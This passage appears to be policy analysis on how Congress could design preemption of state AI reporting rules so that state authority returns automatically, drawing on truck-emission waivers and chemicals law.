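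Agreements are weaker when the companies want to leave them. In 2023 Daimler, Volvo and other truck makers promised to meet California's truck standards. After Congress canceled the waivers in 2025, four of them sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act preempts state enforcement of standards that lack a waiver. A developer could make a similar argument against New York if the state treated a voluntary promise as a binding rule.

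Congress could also make state authority return automatically. The chemicals law has a version of this, in which the pause ends when EPA's deadline for the risk evaluation passes, even if EPA hasn't finished. An AI law could end preemption of state reporting rules if the Commerce Department missed its deadline for writing federal ones, or if it later repealed them. Such a clause would have mattered in February 2026, when EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for cars but maintained that states still couldn't set their own.

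An administration could avoid triggering the clause by keeping a federal duty in law but not enforcing it. Congress could make the return of authority depend on enforcement instead, but courts would then have to decide how little enforcement would trigger the clause. Developers could also fairly complain that fifty states could regain their powers on the same day. Congress could ease that problem by returning authority first to states whose rules had already received a waiver, and letting other states copy those rules for a year or two before writing their own.
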